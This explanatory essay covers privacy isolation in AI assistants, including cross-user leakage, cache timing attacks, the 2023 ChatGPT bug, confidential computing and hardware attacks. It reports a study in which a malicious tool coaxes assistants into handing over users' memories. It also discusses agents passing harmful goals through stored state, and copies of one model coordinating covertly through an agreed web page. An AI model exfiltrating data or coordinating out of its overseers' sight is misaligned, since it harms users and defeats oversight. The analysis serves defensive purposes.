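Non-interference requires more than stopping users from retrieving each other's notes, because a note hidden from a user can still change the order of the notes that user sees. For example, keyword search often gives rare words more weight. A simple weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of notes in the store and n is the number that contain the word.

Suppose an employee at Marlow has one note about Tarn and another about a lease, and searches for both words. The company's store holds 1,000 notes, of which one mentions Tarn and ten mention a lease. The weights are ln(1,000/1) = 6.9 for "Tarn" and ln(1,000/10) = 4.6 for "lease", so the Tarn note ranks first. Colleagues then write 99 private notes about Tarn. The weight of "Tarn" falls to ln(1,099/100) = 2.4, the weight of "lease" barely changes, and the lease note now ranks first. The filter has hidden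 all the colleagues' notes, but an employee who noticed the change could guess that colleagues had started writing about Tarn.

A memory store can avoid this by counting words separately for each user, as the large-scale store in *RedMem-Store* (2026) does. Most users have so few notes that searching one user's notes directly also takes less computation than using separate indexes for meaning and for other details.

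### Who was present when the assistant learned a fact

Filtering by user isn't enough when one person belongs to several groups. Suppose Marlow's analyst has a personal assistant that can join group chats. In one chat, the analyst discusses the £300 million loan with the finance director. Later, in another, the analyst and the personnel officer ask the same assistant about a start date for new contracts. The analyst is allowed to see the assistant's note about the loan, so a filter that checks only the analyst's identity would let it into the second chat.

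Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes recording who was present when the assistant learned each fact. If A is that audience and V is the set of people in the current chat, the software may copy the fact into the context only if

V ⊆ A

which means that everyone in V is also in A. The personnel officer was not in the first chat, so the software leaves the loan out. If the analyst asks alone, V contains only the analyst and the assistant can use the note. When the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

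No forbidden fact entered the context in any of Liu's 79 invented scenarios, including 16 in which the software had to fall back on public facts. As Liu acknowledges, the rule guarantees this result, so the test shows only that the software followed the rule. Summaries of everything known about a person or company could not be checked this way because they may mix facts from several audiences, so Liu's system withholds them from everyone except the assistant's owner.

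The rule does not prevent aggregation when the same audience may see both pieces, such as the two remarks about Ben's vote. Information-flow control goes a little further by labeling data and passing the labels on to anything derived from it. A conclusion drawn from two private chats would then be available only to people who could read both. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites *Agents That Know Too Much* as finding that this is the only existing control that covers inference across sessions. But it would not protect Ben if both remarks were public.

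### A connected tool can collect from many accounts

Assistants often send stored information to outside tools for good reasons, such as giving a travel site the user's travel dates. Gao and colleagues showed that a malicious tool can get an assistant to send far more than the task requires. The tool never breaks the boundary between accounts, because each assistant sends its own user's memories.

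In simulations with 200 records in each memory, the tool obtained 80% of the records when users called it often and 47% when they called it 20 times. In tests with the same kind of artificial memory on two commercial platforms for building agents, the rates ranged from about 30% to 68%. Instructing the assistant not to transmit private data reduced the 80% rate to 32.5%. These figures come from a determined attack on test data and don't show how often real tools behave this way.

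One tool may serve thousands of users, and the sign-in process can reveal each user's identity to it. Its developer could therefore pool memories that the provider had kept apart. Gao and colleagues recommend using software outside the model to limit each tool to the kinds of memory it needs, so that a cleverly worded message cannot override the limit.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

The software an assistant runs on can also mix up users' data. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time.

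OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache. The servers kept a set of open connections to the cache and reused them for different users. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for answers, and the software normally took the answers out in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue. The next request on that connection could then receive that answer, even if the new request came from a different user. Usually the data was the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, the software treated the data as valid.

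Such cancellations became much more common after OpenAI made a change to its servers at 1 a.m. Pacific time. During the next nine hours, the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. These included names, email and billing addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI said very few people's payment details had reached someone else. The 1.2% does not include everyone whose conversation titles were visible.

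Nobody could choose whose data they received, so the bug was a poor way to investigate Marlow or Tarn. But it shows that a correct account system is not enough if the layer below it returns the wrong person's data. OpenAI repaired the library and added checks that cached data belonged to the user who had requested it, much like the last of the three fixes in *MemLeak*.

### What a fast reply can reveal

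A shared cache can leak information without returning anyone's data. It speeds up replies to prompts that begin the same way as a recent one, so an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this with accounts they controlled.

1. The "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent.
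2. The "attacker" account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first piece of the reply arrived.
3. For comparison, the researchers timed completely new random prompts.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

If the victim's prompt has no effect on the attacker's waiting times, the two distributions are identical. The audit therefore tested for non-interference in response time. The researchers set a threshold with a false alarm rate of one in 100 million.

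Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache between different customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of a model that turns text into lists of numbers. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models in the audit shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said. Gu and colleagues told the providers their results before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. The audit is two years old, so it is weak evidence about what any provider does today.

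An attacker also has to guess the text. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, and their detection was no better than chance with short prompts, so a one-line question from Marlow would have been safe. The risk is greater for long documents that follow a known template. Someone who suspected the merger could fill in a standard agreement with both firms' names, send it to the assistant and see whether the reply came unusually fast. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, and the researchers expect it to preserve much of the speed gained from caching, because different users seldom send the same long text.

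Hardware can also leak data between sessions. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one customer of a shared graphics processor read data that another customer's session had left in the processor's memory. That data could include stored calculations from a conversation, which an attacker can use to reconstruct the text.

A developer can look for some of these leaks by planting a marker. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) suggests storing a long random string as one customer, then using the system as another customer and searching the replies, caches and logs for it. This works well for copied text but would miss a changed ranking or a faster reply. To detect those, the developer would need a comparison like Gu and colleagues', run with and without the first customer's activity.

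### Isolation as a limit on the AI system

Isolation also limits what an AI system itself can learn from its users. Suppose four copies of a model answer the four questions from Marlow and Tarn. Each copy's reply depends on the weights, its own context and some random numbers. If Y₁ is the first copy's reply and C₁ and C₂ are the contexts of the first two copies, then with fixed weights and no connection between the sessions,

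I(Y₁; C₂ | C₁) = 0

Someone who already knows the first copy's context learns nothing more about the second copy's context from the first copy's reply. None of the four copies can use the other three questions to work out the merger, however intelligent the model is. To do that, they would need a channel, which is a route for information to pass from one session to another.

Information can pass between users and sessions through memory, training on conversations, and files that several agents share. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory agent that records one researcher's methods in a common "playbook" and then reveals the unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing. Any copy of the system with web access can also read published transcripts, such as the shared chats that search engines indexed.

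Stored state can carry goals as well as facts. Lin and colleagues report evidence that agents given harmful goals can leave them in stored state for later agents to pursue, including agents that run on a different model.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the broadest case for building AI systems with limits of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Many discussions of advanced AI had instead assumed a single agent with lasting goals and access to everything it had learned. A translation service, for example, needs the text and a good knowledge of both languages, but not a memory of earlier customers or any long-term plans.

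On this view, general ability comes from the whole collection of services and from the ability to develop new ones. Services can still improve with use, but developers control learning from experience as a separate process, rather than each service learning for its own ends. Drexler also argued that developers can make it hard for AI systems to collude by giving them different training and tasks and limiting what the systems know about one another and can communicate.

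An assistant with no memory and fixed weights is close to a bounded service. Newer products are moving away from this design. OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse remember what users want and act across their apps, and Cursor retrains its model on users' reactions every few hours. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that systems able to act for themselves would outcompete those that only answer questions. Developers can build bounded services, but they may lose customers.

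### Copies that act alike without communicating

A more direct objection is that copies with identical weights may act alike without exchanging information. If a thousand investors ask a thousand copies about the same worrying news, many may recommend selling the same share. The effect on the share's price could be much the same as if the copies had coordinated.

Shared weights also make it risky to use one copy to check another. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1%, but two copies that miss exactly the same faults will still miss 10%.

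Correlation could even help copies find a channel for exchanging information. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Copies of one model should be better than people at choosing the same place, because they reason in nearly the same way. If they had a motive to exchange information and could write to the web, they might choose the same obscure page without discussing it.

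The copies would still need to write to that page and read from it. Because their weights are identical, one copy might be able to predict where another would leave a message, but not what a user in Osaka had just typed. The objection is therefore strong against relying on isolation to prevent coordinated behaviour, but much weaker against relying on it to prevent aggregation. Using several different models, as Drexler suggested, would make their behaviour less correlated, though models trained on much the same text may still share many habits.

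### What separation costs

Keeping strangers' information apart seems to have few drawbacks. *RedMem-Store* searches small separate collections efficiently, and most people don't want to use a stranger's notes. Separation has more drawbacks within one person's affairs or one team's work, where people often use an assistant to combine information. Someone planning a trip may want the assistant to use their calendar, their emails and last month's chat about a hotel.

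Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested IsolateGPT, which keeps an assistant's tools apart from one another rather than its users. It completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected assistant, and gave false alarms in up to 20% of cases on tasks that required several tools. The researchers' own system tracks where information has come from and intervenes only when that information is about to take a forbidden route, and it completed about as many tasks as the unprotected assistant. They were comparing their own work with a rival's, but the result suggests that much of the loss in performance comes from separating things too broadly.

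Isolation can also hide misuse, because someone can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and give each part to a different session. No single session would contain enough information for the model to refuse. A provider can find such cases by comparing accounts, as Anthropic did with the spam operation, but only if it can still analyse the conversations.

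## Keeping conversations from the provider

Separate stores and caches can keep Marlow's questions away from Tarn's staff, but the provider still holds both firms' questions. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, wrote that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT logs, some of which contained personal information. Privacy settings may not change this. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting users lock chosen chats with a PIN, which hides them from the account's history and search. The lock doesn't affect how OpenAI stores the chats or uses them for training, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026).

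To limit the provider's own access to conversations, the user's device can run the model, the provider can promise to store nothing, or the provider can process the text in hardware it cannot look into.

### Running the model on the user's device

If a model runs on someone's phone or laptop, their conversations can stay on the device, where no provider has a log to search. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, consider AI features less concerning when they run entirely on the device, but note that some AI features need more computing power than a device has.

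Memory is one limit on which models people can run on their own devices. A model with N weights stored at b bits each takes up N × b / 8 bytes. At 4 bits each, 3 billion weights take 1.5 GB, which a recent phone can hold. The 20-billion-weight model that Mollaeefar and colleagues used to search for disclosures would take 10 GB and need a good laptop. A model with a trillion weights would take 500 GB.

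A small local model can instead remove details before the text goes to a larger one. OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks names, email addresses, phone numbers and account details, and can run on the user's machine, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter*. It might remove the firms' names from the questions about the merger, but the provider would still have the email addresses on the accounts, the size of the loan and the two working weeks.

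### Promising to store nothing

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after answering a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as an option for eligible businesses that connect their own software to its models. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

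Zero retention leaves no old conversations for an intruder to steal or a court to demand. But the customer still has to trust the provider's promise not to keep the text, which passes through the provider's machines in readable form. A dishonest employee with enough access could copy it there without the customer noticing.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with a check that the user's device carries out. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the processor seals off. The processor encrypts this part's memory, so the server's main operating system and its administrators cannot read it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, gives the steps in detail. Slightly simplified, they are:

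1. When the protected system starts, the processor calculates a short code, m, from the software it loads. This is the measurement. Any change to the software changes m.
2. The user's phone connects and sends a random number, n. The server creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The other, K, is public.
3. The processor signs m, n and a code calculated from K, using a secret key specific to that chip. This signed report is the attestation.
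4. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip, that n is the number it sent, and that m appears in a log of Meta's released software that an outside company, Cloudflare, maintains. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the protected system can read it. The model runs there and on a graphics processor that has passed a similar check.
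6. The server encrypts the reply, sends it back and discards the conversation.

The random number stops an impostor from reusing an old report. Because of the log, Meta cannot run different software without leaving a record that outsiders can find. While Meta's system chooses a server, the phone's request goes through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address. An anonymous token shows that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user without revealing which one. Together, the relay and the token make it difficult for a Meta employee to steer a chosen person to a machine the employee has tampered with.

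Attestation shows which software is running, but someone still has to read the code to find out whether it is safe. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and their standing instructions private.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the processor took its measurement. A malicious employee could have used these settings to add a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. In another, the attestation report did not include the phone's random number, so someone who broke into a server once could have run a fake server indefinitely.

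Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partially before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that the hardware can support private AI features, but only if developers get hundreds of details right.

### Apple, Google and Meta compared

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google and Meta followed with similar systems in 2025.

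| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | Suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones | WhatsApp summaries, writing help and Incognito Chat |
| What the device verifies | Apple has approved the software | The server passes attestation | The chip is genuine and the software is in Cloudflare's log |
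| Who else can check | Researchers, using published software and test access to servers | NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired | NCC Group, Trail of Bits and eligible researchers |
| What the company can log | Types of log entry approved in advance | Aggregate statistics | Approved log entries, counts and error reports |

Ernst & Young also reports on Apple's controls over server setup, as described in Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). NCC Group reviewed Google's overall design, the library that encrypts its connections, and its relay, according to InfoQ (2025). NCC Group found that timing differences at the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret.

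In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google servers with Nvidia chips, having previously used only its own hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it records every Google machine involved in a ledger whose existing entries it cannot change. For components that could leak data, it requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent vendors, so a fault in one vendor's chip should not be enough to make a phone trust a compromised server. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

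All three systems are best suited to tasks that need no stored data. In Meta's system, the phone sends the conversation so far with every message, and account memory could work the same way. This is harder for an assistant such as OpenAI's dots, which may need to work while the phone is off, or for a memory that colleagues share. Such features need storage outside the phone, although the user could hold the key to it.

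Web searches also send information outside the protected system. When Meta's assistant needs current information, it sends a search in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it limits each prompt to five searches of up to 100 characters each. That is enough room for details such as "Marlow Tarn merger 15 March", which is 27 characters long. Users can turn web search off.

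ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not seem to handle ordinary consumer chats this way by default as of early December 2026. Apple comes closest, because its devices automatically use Private Cloud Compute for Apple Intelligence tasks they can't handle themselves. Meta's Incognito Chat is a general assistant that runs on protected hardware, but people have to choose it, according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026). On 25 November OpenAI announced that it was testing its own version, Private Inference, with a few customers. The customers are businesses, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), and the product is an early "alpha" with no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

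### Attacks on protected hardware

Someone who can open the server may be able to get around these protections. In autumn 2025 a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and DDR4, a common type of memory. The board behaves normally while the server starts, then secretly redirects memory requests to other locations. The team used it to read data that Intel's SGX protection had encrypted and to defeat attestation on AMD's chips.

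Weeks later, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that intercepts the traffic between processor and memory. It works on the newer DDR5 memory and costs less than $1,000. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values. The researchers could work out a secret key by watching a processor use it. They recovered Intel attestation keys and used them to forge reports that passed verification. They also showed that stolen keys could undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors.

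Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to resist physical attacks. That answer is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud supplier to guard the building, but less reassuring for the user of an AI assistant, because the provider or its cloud supplier has physical access, and the system is supposed to keep both out. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes the related point that confidential computing shifts trust to the hardware makers without removing the need for it.

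Forged reports are especially dangerous because an attacker could use one compromised chip to make a fake server anywhere look genuine. Meta now lists the machines that phones may trust, so a key taken from a chip bought elsewhere should not work. Apple's ledger of Google machines serves a similar purpose. Neither list protects against tampering with a listed machine.

Random routing makes it harder to collect related conversations. If an attacker has altered one of 10,000 servers, the chance that all four questions from Marlow and Tarn reach it is one in 10¹⁶. With half the servers altered, the chance that all four reach altered servers is only about 6%. An outsider would struggle to alter that many, but a provider that owned the servers might manage it if enough of its staff kept quiet.

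Meta acknowledges that its Nvidia graphics processors do not encrypt their memory, and that the current generation does not encrypt the links between processors. It argues that the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting data on them reduce the risk. The lack of equipment may be a temporary obstacle, since the TEE.fail researchers built their own for a different kind of link.

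### Statistics without readable conversations

Protected hardware can also produce statistics about conversations without showing the text to the provider. Google published such a system, Provably Private Insights, in October 2025 and used it to study how people use the Recorder app on its Pixel phones.

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it.
2. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program whose measurement matches one of those the phone allowed.
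3. Inside the protected hardware, a language model assigns each transcript to a category.
4. The program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise under differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result. Only the noisy totals leave.

Urania's noise protects people only from readers of the published results. Here, the noise also limits what Google learns, if the hardware and software work as intended. If the transcripts were chats about fertility treatment, Google might see a noisy count of 15 but not the chat from Nadia's sister.

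The approved program could not simply query the data about Marlow and Tarn instead, because changing its query would change its measurement. As with any differentially private count, the system must still limit how often a program can use the data, and a sudden rise in one town's conversations about redundancy pay would still show up in the totals.

### Finding misuse in conversations nobody can read

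A provider that cannot read conversations also cannot search them for coordinated misuse, such as the spam operation that Anthropic found by comparing accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each session and then discarding it is not enough. Serious attackers spread their work across sessions and accounts, and a thief using an employee's stolen password may be detectable only by a change in behaviour over time. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention for business customers with its Fable 5 model.

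OpenAI accepts that some risks appear only across several interactions, but disputes that its staff need to see the text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without broad access to users' data.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed using software to look for patterns in conversations that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the company receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can see the details and decide whether to share them. Anthropic's version sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well if someone is using a stolen password, but less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse.

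Anthropic planned to introduce its system in stages from autumn 2026, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. OpenAI was testing its own with early customers in August.

In both designs, software still combines the conversations, although the provider's employees do not read them. Limiting what the software can report is useful. For example, an alert with 16 possible types and four levels of severity could carry at most log₂(16 × 4) = 6 bits. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether Marlow is about to merge. The list of questions the software may be used to answer, and who can change that list, therefore matter more than the length of the answers. Running the software in protected hardware would let customers check that nobody had changed it, provided they could also inspect what it does.

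Meta's Incognito Chat gives the company less information about users' conversations. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the assistant steers users away from harmful subjects, refuses some requests and can eventually stop responding, according to Good Morning America. Meta designed the underlying system to hide the results of any such automated checks from its own staff. These checks can stop an openly dangerous conversation, but someone who splits a harmful task into ten innocent-looking chats could appear to be ten different people. Meta limits how many times a phone can use each anonymous token, which may slow bulk misuse but doesn't reveal what the chats have in common.

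The same protections would make it harder for police to obtain conversations. If the provider has neither readable text nor the keys, police would need the user's phone or the business customer's own records. A court might order a provider to change its software to copy future chats. With a system like Meta's, the provider would have to add the new version to the public log, where researchers might notice it. A government could also pressure the chip maker, whose keys the whole system relies on.

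Users may also need a record of their conversations. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks people's questions to an AI system should stay private but warns of a lack of accountability for its answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. Incognito chats disappear by default, so someone who followed bad medical advice from one might have no copy to show a doctor or a court.
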